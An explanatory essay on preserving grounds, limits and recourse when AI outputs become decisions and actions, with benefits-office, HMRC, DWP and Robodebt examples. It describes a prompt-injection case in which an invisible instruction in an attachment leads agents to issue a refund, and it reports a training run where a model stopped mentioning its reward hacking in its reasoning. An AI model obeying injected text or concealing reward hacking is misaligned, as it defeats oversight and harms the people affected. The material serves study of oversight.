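# Preserving grounds, limits and recourse when AI outputs drive decisions and actions

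## What changes when an AI output is acted on

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applicants, flag suspicious benefit claims and, increasingly, carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing files. An output is the score, label, text, recommendation or proposed call to other software that such a system produces. An output by itself changes nothing outside the computer. It begins to matter when a person or organisation commits to doing something because of it (a decision), and when someone or something carries out that decision (an action), such as by making a payment, sending a notice or deleting a file.

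Information gets lost between an AI output and the action based on it. The evidence may stay in a database, and a warning that the model works only for certain cases may sit in a document its users have never opened. The affected person, meaning anyone the decision or action concerns, may learn of the decision only when their payments stop. People's ability to check the decision, and undo it if it was wrong, depends on how much of this information reaches them. This is true both when an official uses a risk score and when an AI agent acts. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps through software tools without a person approving each one.

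### From information to action

At a benefits office, a mismatch between a claimant's declared income and her employer's payroll record is information. A prompt to review her claim is a recommendation. The office makes a decision when a caseworker, or a rule in the software, determines that she owes £600. It acts when it sends the letter and starts the deductions.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) listed four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing it. Designers can automate each to a different extent, so a machine may analyse the information and implement an action that a person selected.

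The draft *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, and its national AI institute, The Alan Turing Institute, sorts outputs into predictions, recommendations and classifications, then uses "decision" for whatever action follows. This is convenient for explaining AI to the public, but it hides the interval between decision and action, when someone could still stop a letter from going out. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and argue that controls should tighten at each step. They point out that scoring a credit applicant differs, both legally and in its level of risk, from having an agent reject the applicant and record the refusal.

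In one worked example, three AI agents handle citizens' grievances for an Indian revenue department. A scanned attachment contains an instruction, invisible on the page but readable by the model, to refund 5,000 rupees and close the file. The first agent summarises the attachment faithfully. The second treats the summary as part of the file and asks for the refund. The third has access to the refund tool. At this point, "process the refund" is only output text. It becomes a decision when a planning component adopts it as the next step, and an action when the software calls the payment tool with credentials that can move money. If the designers feed the model's text straight to the payment tool, the output, decision and action happen in one event, and nobody can intervene between them.

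An error becomes more harmful and harder to correct as more people and systems come to rely on it. A wrong score that nobody reads harms nobody and is easy to recompute. Once it reaches a caseworker as a recommendation, it can mislead the person who was supposed to catch it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 low-confidence items, the ones that most needed human judgement. Seeing the model's two candidate answers made people much more accurate on items the model got right, but it didn't meaningfully help on items the model got wrong, where people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

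After the decision, the office's books show a debt, and only someone entitled to reopen the case can correct it. After the office acts on the decision, correcting the mistake takes a second action, which seldom restores everything. Darapaneni and co-authors point out that whether an action is reversible depends on its effects in the world, not on the database. Recalling an e-mail, for example, doesn't undo the fact that people have read it. Similarly, a claimant who receives a mistaken debt notice may have borrowed money to pay it before the apology arrives.

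An error becomes harder to correct as an output moves through decision to action. Before the decision, a caseworker need only change her mind. Between decision and action, someone can pull the letter from the queue. After the letter goes out, the office has to repair the damage. Automation mostly shortens the time between decision and action, so a letter that once sat in a tray overnight can leave within a second. A longer wait helps only if it ends in a checkpoint, a point at which a person or a rule can stop the action before it takes effect. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading order that is approved, waits in a queue while conditions change, and goes out as though the approval still held.

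The passage also begins earlier than the four steps suggest. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that a system's power over people often starts before any final decision, when its designers turn need into a predicted cost, merit into a score and risk into a probability. A caseworker who overrules a flag still uses the office's definition of a suspicious claim. Reviewing decisions one at a time will not reveal a fault in that definition.

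### Grounds, limits, authority and recourse

Four things need to survive the passage, and they are easy to run together.

Grounds are the evidence and inference rules that support an output. For the claimant above, they are the payroll record, her declaration, and the rule that a mismatch of that size suggests an overpayment. Limits are the uncertainty in that support and the conditions and scope within which it holds. Here they include how often such mismatches have an innocent explanation and whether the rule works for people with two jobs. Authority is permission to commit or act. It has its own scope, such as debts up to a certain sum, and is separate from whether the output is right. Recourse, in the wide sense, is any route by which an affected person can get a decision reviewed, reversed or changed in future.

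An office can have any of these without the others. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested thoroughly in ordinary markets. When a severe disruption hits, the test results are still genuine, and the agent, its tools and its credentials have not changed, but the results no longer apply to the conditions in which it is trading. The grounds are intact, but the agent is operating outside its limits. Shajari therefore counts a piece of evidence only if it is both valid and applicable now.

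Being right about a case also doesn't give a person or an AI agent the authority to act on it. A trainee may spot a real overpayment but have no power to raise a debt, and an agent may correctly work out that a refund is due but have no permission to pay it. The reverse is more common and more harmful, as when an office with full legal power to recover overpayments uses it on someone who owes nothing. Shajari adds that technical access doesn't show that an action is justified, because an agent can hold working credentials for an action that current evidence and policy no longer support.

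A confidence score can be mistaken for a single answer to whether to act on an AI output. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats an AI system's evidence, recommendation and reported confidence as distinct outputs and warns against merging them into one measure of trust. For example, a system may report 95% confidence in a recommendation to recover £600. That score does not show which records support the debt or who may order its recovery, and the system may be right less than 95% of the time when it reports such a score.

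Recourse matters even when everything else has gone well, because an office cannot know in advance which of its decisions are mistaken. It therefore has to offer everyone a way to have their decisions reviewed, including people it has judged correctly. Recourse in this sense is broader than two related ideas. Algorithmic recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time, such as paying down a loan before reapplying for credit. Contestation is a challenge to a decision already made, on the ground that it was wrong. A claimant whom the office has wrongly accused of taking too much money needs a way to contest the decision, because she has nothing about herself to change.

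While recourse belongs to the affected person, accountability puts a duty on whoever made the decision. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relation between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the last part essential because the possibility of a sanction, even one never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He writes "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. Openness alone does not meet this definition, because an office can publish its model's error rates without any particular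 body examining them. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for officials who behave well. With AI it can be hard to say who the actor is. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, has the forum question a responsible party about the AI, and agrees that there is no accountability without a sanction. The forum also needs records good enough to support its questioning.

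### A benefits office with 100,000 claimants

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to check 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom it has overpaid. The model flags 90% of the overpaid claimants and 5% of the rest. A caseworker sees each flag, and a system then sends the claimant a debt notice.

| | Overpaid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
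| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,700 flags, 1,800 (27%) are right. The flags are still useful for deciding which files to check, because the office would have to open about 90,000 files at random to find 1,800 overpayments. But if the caseworker approves a debt notice for every flag, 4,900 people will receive a demand for money they do not owe.

The grounds for a flag can be lost between the model and the caseworker. A payroll mismatch may have triggered the flag, but if her screen shows only a red marker, she cannot tell a real discrepancy from a late entry by the employer. Something similar happened at HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which in 2025 began using Home Office travel data to find Child Benefit claimants who had left the country. The scheme matched records and used no AI model, but a match served as a flag. Some of the travel records were airline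 bookings that nobody had used. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such case, in which a family's child had a seizure at the departure gate.

Limits can be lost at the same screen, if the 27% does not appear beside the flag, and again in the notice, which states a debt as a plain fact. They can also be lost earlier, when an office changes a process but still expects the same results. HMRC's 2024 pilot had checked the matches against payroll tax records. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, the full scheme dropped that check from the early stages, and the people it caught included residents of Northern Ireland who had flown home through airports in the Republic of Ireland. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error*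 (2026), calculated that HMRC confirmed 38% of the matches it investigated to be ineligible claimants, compared with 54% in the pilot. The drop may have other causes too, but the pilot's figure came from a process that HMRC no longer used.

Recourse can fail at the last step if the notice gives no reasons and no route of challenge, or if deductions begin before the claimant can reply. According to the UK Parliament page on the inquiry into the scheme, HMRC at first suspended payments immediately, before telling claimants. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal document that gave "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility" as a benefit of suspending first. Families were thus expected to supply the missing check themselves, after their payments had stopped. The National Audit Office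 reports that HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants between August 2025 and February 2026. HMRC has since stopped suspending payments before telling claimants.

HMRC stopped payments to about 23,800 families. When The Detail reported the breakdown, roughly 13,700 had been suspended wrongly, about 9,600 were ineligible, and 500 cases remained open. HMRC did use the travel data to find real overpayments, and the National Audit Office puts the estimated gross savings from these enquiries at £60 million, though HMRC had first assumed £128 million for the year.

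Another British scheme was wrong about a larger share of the people it flagged, but did less harm to each of them. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used an algorithm to pick out housing benefit claims for review. *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that two out of three high-risk cases in the pilot had involved a wrong payment. In live use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate and more than 200,000 people were investigated needlessly, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The reviews were intrusive, and Big Brother Watch estimates that they wasted about £4.4 million. But a wrong flag led to a review, whereas a wrong match at HMRC stopped a family's payments before anyone had asked them a question.

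## What an AI output rests on

A caseworker who sees only a red marker has a conclusion but nothing to judge it by. The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin named what she lacks in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). He complained that logicians sort every argument into premises and a conclusion, and so give statements with quite different functions the same label. He based his own model on how lawyers argue a case.

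### The parts of an argument

Toulmin's stock example concerns a man called Harry, who was born in Bermuda and so is presumably a British subject. The claim is that Harry is a British subject. His birthplace is the data, which Toulmin later called the grounds. The warrant connects the data to the claim, and here it is the rule that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The nationality statutes support that rule and are its backing. "Presumably" is the qualifier, which marks how strongly the warrant supports the claim. The rebuttal covers the circumstances in which the conclusion would fail, for instance if both of Harry's parents were foreign nationals.

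Grounds in the broader sense used for AI outputs take in the data, the warrant and the backing together. For the claimant whom the benefits office suspects of owing £600, the parts are these:

| Part | In the benefits case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The office has overpaid her by £600 |
| Data | Her declared income and her employer's payroll record, which disagree |
| Warrant | A mismatch of this size means an overpayment |
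| Backing | The results of the office's past checks on flagged claims |
| Qualifier | "Possibly", since 27% of flags are right |
| Rebuttal | Unless the employer entered her pay late, or entered someone else's pay under her name |

The warrant is the weak part, because an office that turns every flag into a debt assumes that a mismatch always means an overpayment, when its past checks support that conclusion for only about one flag in four. The flag is still strong support for checking her file but poor support for claiming that she owes £600. The office can go from checking files to claiming debts without anyone changing the data.

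Nobody wrote down the warrant for a trained model's output. The model learned associations from past cases, and the closest thing to a rule is that claimants who resemble this one in certain respects have often been overpaid. The backing for that rule is the model's record on cases where the office knows the answer. Because the rule describes a group, the caseworker still needs evidence about this claimant, such as payslips, to reach a conclusion about her.

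### Claims that gain standing on the way

An AI agent is in the caseworker's position every time one of its tools returns a result. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) defines the support for a claim P as a pair, ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations behind P and I is the set of admissible inference rules that lead from O to P. This is in effect a simplified version of Toulmin's model, though the paper calls the whole pair "warrant", a word Toulmin kept for the rule alone. A step in the agent's work strengthens P only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, however fluent or confident the agent's output is. A validated rule is one that someone has established independently of the model, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm.

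They call it semantic laundering when software treats a weakly supported claim as well supported because it passed through a trusted interface, even though no observation or rule was added to support it. In their medical example, an agent asks an "expert" tool, which is a second language model, about a patient's symptoms. The tool returns a hypothesis, "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin", with a confidence of 0.65. The agent's software records this as an observation and then lets the agent state the diagnosis without qualification, although nobody has examined the patient in the meantime.

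The patient may really have pneumonia, because laundering concerns a claim's standing rather than its truth. In hallucination, by contrast, a model produces false content. Romanchuk and Bondar compare laundering to a puzzle that the philosopher Edmund Gettier published in 1963. A person can have a good reason for a true belief and still not know it, because the reason has nothing to do with what makes the belief true. For example, someone may read the right time off a stopped clock.

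Their remedy is to label tools by what they do. An observer tool, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the world outside the system. A computation tool, such as a sort or a filter, transforms existing observations by fixed rules and adds no new statement about the world. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements. The software may treat results from observers and computations as observations, but never results from generators, however capable the model. Common agent frameworks append every tool result to the agent's context without making this distinction.

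The labels would have stopped the pneumonia diagnosis. They are less reliable where a database holds things that are not observations, because an observer tool shows only what a record says, and the record itself may be unsupported. If the first of the three agents handling grievances for the Indian revenue department had saved its summary of the attachment to the case file, a later query would have fetched the summary through an observer tool, and a generator's text would have been labelled an observation. HM Revenue & Customs had a similar problem without AI when its query returned genuine travel records, some of which described flights that nobody took.

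### Whether one model can vouch for another

Romanchuk and Bondar go further and argue that in most present-day agents circular justification cannot be avoided. Their theorem of inevitable self-licensing has three premises:

1. The agent's statements and its tools' results belong to a single type, and the software treats them as interchangeable.
2. The software accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever class of tool produced it.
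3. The software gives each statement a status (assert it, assert it with conditions, or refuse), and text from a language model can influence that status.

In the proof, an agent writes a claim, p₁, and then calls a tool containing a second model, which returns p₂, a statement about p₁. By the second premise, p₂ becomes an observation, and by the third, it helps settle the status of p₁. Because both statements are of the same type and come from the same kind of process, Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that claims of this kind license themselves. As corollaries, they add that using one language model to judge another is unsound unless the software distinguishes their roles, and that a stronger judge would not fix this.

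The second premise causes most of the trouble, and it is a fair description of the frameworks the paper discusses. The paper accepts that this premise causes trouble only when generators are among the tools. The first premise gives the proof less support than it needs. Two witnesses at a trial both give the same type of statement, testimony, and the second can still corroborate the first. Their evidence would be circular if the second witness knew only what the first had told him. An agent can be in that situation, when the second model sees the first model's summary and none of the records, but the premises don't guarantee it. The third premise says only that model text *can* influence a claim's status, which is too little to make circularity inevitable.

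The corollary about judges fails once someone has measured how often the judge is wrong. Suppose half of 100 claims are true, and a judge model accepts 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. It accepts 45 true claims and 30 false ones, so an accepted claim has a 60% chance of being true, up from 50% before the check. A stricter judge that accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones accepts 45 true claims and 5 false ones, which raises the chance to 90%.

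The value of a checker's approval depends on the ratio of its acceptance rate for true claims to its acceptance rate for false ones, which is 1.5 for the lenient checker and 9 for the strict one. At a ratio of 1, approval is worthless as evidence, however persuasive the checker's argument. The lenient checker is more informative when it rejects a claim. It rejects 5 true claims and 20 false ones, so a rejection lowers the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 20%.

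This evidence even fits the ⟨O, I⟩ definition. The checker's verdict is a new observation, and tests on cases with known answers establish a rule for using it. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude "stochastic generation" from the validated rules, so they would probably object, but this rule comes from Bayes' theorem and a set of test results, neither of which the model wrote. The checker's errors don't disqualify it as an observer, since sensors also err at some measurable rate and count as observers.

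At the benefits office, where 1,800 of 6,700 flags are right, the lenient checker would approve 1,620 flags for real overpayments and 2,940 mistaken ones, so only 36% of the approved flags would be right. The strict checker would approve the same 1,620 but only 490 mistaken ones, raising the share to 77%. If nobody looked further, the office would still send 490 people a demand for money they do not owe.

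Those calculations assume that the checker's error rates hold for the cases the first model flags, which may not be true. If both models learned from the same records, the checker will tend to accept the same false claims that the first model tends to make. Suppose the office runs the lenient checker twice and records two acceptances in the file. A 50% belief rises to 69% if the two runs err independently, but only to 60%, the same as after one acceptance, if the second run just repeats the first.

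So the theorem doesn't prove that models cannot support one another's claims. A narrower criticism of what agents record still holds. Software that records every approval as an observation treats a lenient checker's approval the same as a strict one's. Using a better model makes the approvals more accurate but the record no more informative. An auditor who asks why the system acted will find only that the expert tool recommended it. To make a second model's approval usable as evidence, the software has to record which checker gave it, what material the checker saw, and the checker's error rates on similar cases.

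### Whether written reasoning shows a model's grounds

When a decision traces back to a model's output, the natural next step is to check the model's own explanation. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Safety researchers have welcomed this as a way to check what a model is doing, but Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested it and found that the chain of thought does not always reflect the model's actual reasoning.

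Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of hacking-related terms fell by 61% during the run, while the features of its solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

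The run was small, and no production model came out of it. In a similar run where Google no longer let the grading process see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly level, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. Anyone monitoring the first run by counting mentions would have concluded that hacking had more than halved.

A mention of a shortcut was still a good sign that the model had taken one, but the absence of a mention had become much weaker evidence that it had not. Suppose that half of all solutions take a shortcut and that honest solutions never mention one. A solution with no mention would then have had a 10% chance of hiding a shortcut at the start of the run and a 27% chance by the end. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

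Sometimes there is little reasoning text to read. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible words. Some models return only a summary of their reasoning or an encrypted block that outsiders cannot read.

One can also ask whether a model's reasoning stands up to questioning, rather than whether it is faithful. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer. For each dilemma, it separated the reasoning that came before the verdict from the justification the model then gave the reader. A judge model matched each text to one of the argument patterns catalogued by the philosopher Douglas Walton, such as argument from consequences. Each pattern has its own critical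 questions, which work rather like ready-made versions of Toulmin's rebuttal. The judge adapted these questions to the dilemma, and the model had to answer them. Two judge models then scored each defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and together sufficient to support the conclusion.

Most of the models' defences passed, but the judges failed 18.2% of them on at least one criterion. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of the failures. Almost all the failing defences fell short on sufficiency or grounds. They were about as long as the passing ones but used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps". Under questioning, the models tended to weaken a claim rather than defend it or give it up.

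A less expected result was that the reasoning was easier to defend than the justification, by about 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was significant on every measure except the relevance of individual answers, where nearly every defence scored close to the maximum. For every model whose reasoning the judges could read, the pattern of argument changed between reasoning and justification on at least 20% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and about 16% of the justifications.

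The small advantage for reasoning may be partly due to the set-up, because models defending their reasoning saw both texts, while models defending their justification saw only the justification. Claude and Gemini supplied summaries of their reasoning, and GPT-5.4's was encrypted, so Henselmans and colleagues left it out of the comparison. A single judge model assigned all the labels, so some of the changes in pattern may come from inconsistent labelling. A good defence also doesn't prove that the argument produced the verdict, since a model could defend well a reason that played no part in its choice. Still, the justification is the text a member of the public would normally receive, and on a fifth or more of these dilemmas it made a different kind of case from the reasoning before it. For the benefits office, a model's explanation of its flag is a lead to follow up in the payroll record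 and the claimant's payslips, where the grounds are.

### Robodebt

A complete and faithful account of how a system reached its answer would not show whether the reasoning was sound. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used arithmetic that anyone could follow and no machine learning. The department that paid social security benefits compared the earnings people had reported to it with the tax office's annual income figures. Where the two differed, it wrote to the recipient to ask for an explanation. If the recipient did not reply, or could not find payslips that were often years old, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year (or of the period of employment) and calculated a debt.

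The law, however, set entitlement to these benefits by what a person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. A woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, during which she earns nothing. She receives the correct amount. Her annual income is A$19,500, and if the tax record shows her as employed for the whole year, averaging gives A$750 a fortnight. That income would have reduced her benefit by A$300 a fortnight, so the system calculates a debt of A$3,900 for the 13 fortnights.

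In Toulmin's terms, Robodebt applied an unsound warrant to sound data. An annual total shows what someone earned in a given fortnight only if their income was steady, and people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have steady incomes. The rebuttal, "unless her earnings varied", therefore applied to ordinary claimants. Before the scheme, officials had mostly treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and could ask employers for the missing detail. Under Robodebt, a mismatch and an unanswered letter were enough to raise a debt, although a failure to reply is no evidence of what someone earned in a fortnight years ago.

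The case is also hard to handle with the three tool classes. Division by 26 is a fixed transformation of genuine records, so a designer would naturally label it a computation and let its result count as an observation. A$750 is correct as an average, but it becomes a new, unsupported claim about the world when the system treats it as the woman's income in a particular fortnight. Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of laundering covers this error, because no validated rule leads from the annual total to the fortnightly figure. A designer using their labels would miss it unless they also checked how the next step would interpret the result.

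The Federal Court of Australia identified the same fault under the statute in *Amato v Commonwealth* in November 2019. It declared that the demand for payment from Deanna Amato, a former student who had received benefits, was not valid, because the information before the decision-maker could not have satisfied anyone that she owed that amount. The government had conceded the point, so the court made its orders by consent, without a contested trial.

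In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of the class action that followed, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*. He found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

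Some of those people may have been overpaid. The declaration in Amato's case concerned what the department knew when it demanded the money, so it did not depend on whether she had been overpaid. To claim a debt lawfully from any of these people, the department needed evidence of what they had earned in the fortnights for which it had paid them.

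## How far an output can be relied on

Even sound grounds support an output only within limits. At the benefits office, a caseworker may know that a flag has a 27% chance of being right, but she also needs to know which claimants that figure covers and what exactly a flag indicates. An office can get one of these three limits wrong while respecting the other two. All three are limits on what the evidence supports, not on what the system is authorized to do.

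### The question an output answers

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, argue that description, prediction, causal inference and decision are mathematically distinct tasks, and that success at one does not establish success at another. The office could use the same payroll data to make a claim of each kind:

| Kind of claim | Example | What the office needs to support it |
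|---|---|---|
| Description | 1,800 of last year's 6,700 flags were right | Accurate results from reviewing those flags |
| Prediction | 27% of next year's flags will be right | Reason to think next year's claimants will resemble last year's |
| Cause | Reminders to report changes in pay would prevent overpayments | A trial that sends reminders to a random half of claimants |
| Choice | The office should review every flagged claim | The chance of an overpayment, and the costs of reviewing, missing one and accusing someone wrongly |

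The claimants most at risk of being overpaid are not always the ones a reminder would help most. Suppose claimants with irregular pay have a 30% chance of being overpaid, which a reminder cuts to 29%, while people who have just started a job have a 10% chance, which a reminder cuts to 4%. A model that predicts risk ranks the first group higher, but each reminder sent to the second group prevents six times as many overpayments. The average effect of the reminder is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is a claimant's outcome with the reminder and Y(0) is her outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the office needs a trial or some further assumption to estimate this effect. Sosa and Betancourt warn that an AI system asked who should receive a treatment may simply list the people at highest risk.

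How to act on a flag also depends on costs. If a review costs £30 and catching an overpayment recovers £600, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an overpayment is above 5%. If a mistaken demand for repayment does £900 of harm, sending a demand without a review is worthwhile only when that chance is above 60%. A flag that is right 27% of the time therefore justifies a review but not a demand without one.

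### The same flag in a different population

Now suppose the office simplifies its forms, and the share of claimants it overpays falls from 2% to 0.5%. The model is unchanged and still flags 90% of overpaid claimants and 5% of the rest.

| Per 100,000 claimants | 2% overpaid | 0.5% overpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants | 2,000 | 500 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 450 |
| Mistaken flags | 4,900 | 4,975 |
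| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 8% |

If b is the share of claimants who are overpaid (the base rate), d the share of overpaid claimants the model flags, and f the share of other claimants it flags, the chance that a flag is right is db / (db + f(1 − b)). If b falls by three-quarters while d and f stay the same, the number of correct flags also falls by three-quarters. The number of mistaken flags barely changes, because there are almost as many correctly paid claimants as before. A manager who watched only the total number of flags would see it drop from 6,700 to 5,425 and might not suspect that each flag was now much less likely to be right.

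The model's error rates can change too. If many more claimants take second jobs and the model starts to flag 15% of correctly paid people instead of 5%, only 11% of its flags will be right, even if 2% of claimants are overpaid.

The office can notice either change if it records the results of its reviews. But reviewing flagged claims, however many, cannot show how many overpayments the model misses. Sosa and Betancourt make the same point about missing data in general. Without further information or assumptions, no number of observed cases determines what is true of the unobserved ones. To know that the model catches 90% of overpayments, the office has to check a random sample of the claims the model did not flag.

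### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p for every p. For instance, 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence should be correct. Someone has to measure this on cases with known answers, and the result applies to new cases only if they resemble those. For example, a system that attaches "27%" to every flag is calibrated when 2% of claimants are overpaid but heavily overconfident when 0.5% are.

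Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 2% of claimants had been overpaid, a model that gave every claimant a 2% chance of having been overpaid would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify which ones. Researchers therefore also measure whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and stating 50% every time scores 0.25.

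The calibration of current language models varies greatly with the task. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to spot AI-generated portraits, its confidence and accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). On questions about a folder of financial documents, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found that the same model was about 98% confident and about 82% right. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a version called GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its forecasts of success averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine of the conjectures, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than if it had forecast 50% every time.

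Both of the larger gaps may be overstated. On the documents, Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. The conjectures were ones the model itself had picked as having at least a 50% chance, and selecting problems this way favours those whose difficulty it underestimates. Even so, a user who had checked the model's confidence on portraits would have learned little about its confidence on documents or mathematics.

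Sol Ultra's forecasts were still useful for deciding which problems to try first. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75% or more, but only 5 of the other 70. Stated confidence is sometimes less useful than this. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could tell an author's age. For five out of six frontier models, confidence either did not help predict whether they were right or was higher when they were wrong.

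The most accurate model does not always have the best-calibrated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83% right and Claude Opus 4.6 got 76%, but both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better) because Claude's confidence matched its results better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, scored 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

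Part of the trouble may lie in how developers score models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, point out that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering that it doesn't know. Models may still hold better information about their accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about accuracy, in a pattern almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to follow that internal signal substantially reduced the calibration error.

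### Withholding an answer

If an office knows how confident a system is, it can have the system abstain, which means withholding an answer and passing the case to a person when confidence falls below a threshold. This helps only if the system tends to be more confident when it is right. For a threshold of 75% to mean that at least 75% of the answers are right, the system must also be calibrated on the cases at hand. With that threshold, Sol Ultra would have attempted 17 conjectures and resolved 24% of them, which is more than 10% but far less than 75%.

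A change in the population also makes a threshold that used to work less reliable. Suppose the benefits office acts only on claims that a calibrated model scores at 90%. If the share of overpaid claimants falls from 2% to 0.5% and nothing else changes, only 69% of claims with that score will be overpayments, so the office will wrongly accuse about 31 people for every hundred claims it acts on, up from 10.

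Recent models have become better at declining to answer. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which uses revised questions, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged when a model declines. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%.

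Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest "hallucination rate" on the same test, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers, so a model that knows very little can score well by declining often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with 8%.

A low confidence score also doesn't show why the system is unsure. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in one particular answer from uncertainty, the spread of belief over all the possible answers. A model that is 40% sure a debt is £600 might put the other 60% on £610, or spread it between £0 and £2,000. Sometimes the question can't be answered, for example because the employer never filed a payroll record. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that ordinary answer confidence barely separated wrong answers from questions that nobody could have answered. Someone has to check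 the model's work in the first case and obtain the missing record in the second.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer, and guarantees how often the set will contain the truth. The office picks an error rate α, such as 10%, and takes n past cases with known answers that it did not use to train the model. It gives each case a score for how badly the true answer fits the model's prediction. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 999 past cases and an α of 10%, this is the 900th score. For a new claimant, the set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff.

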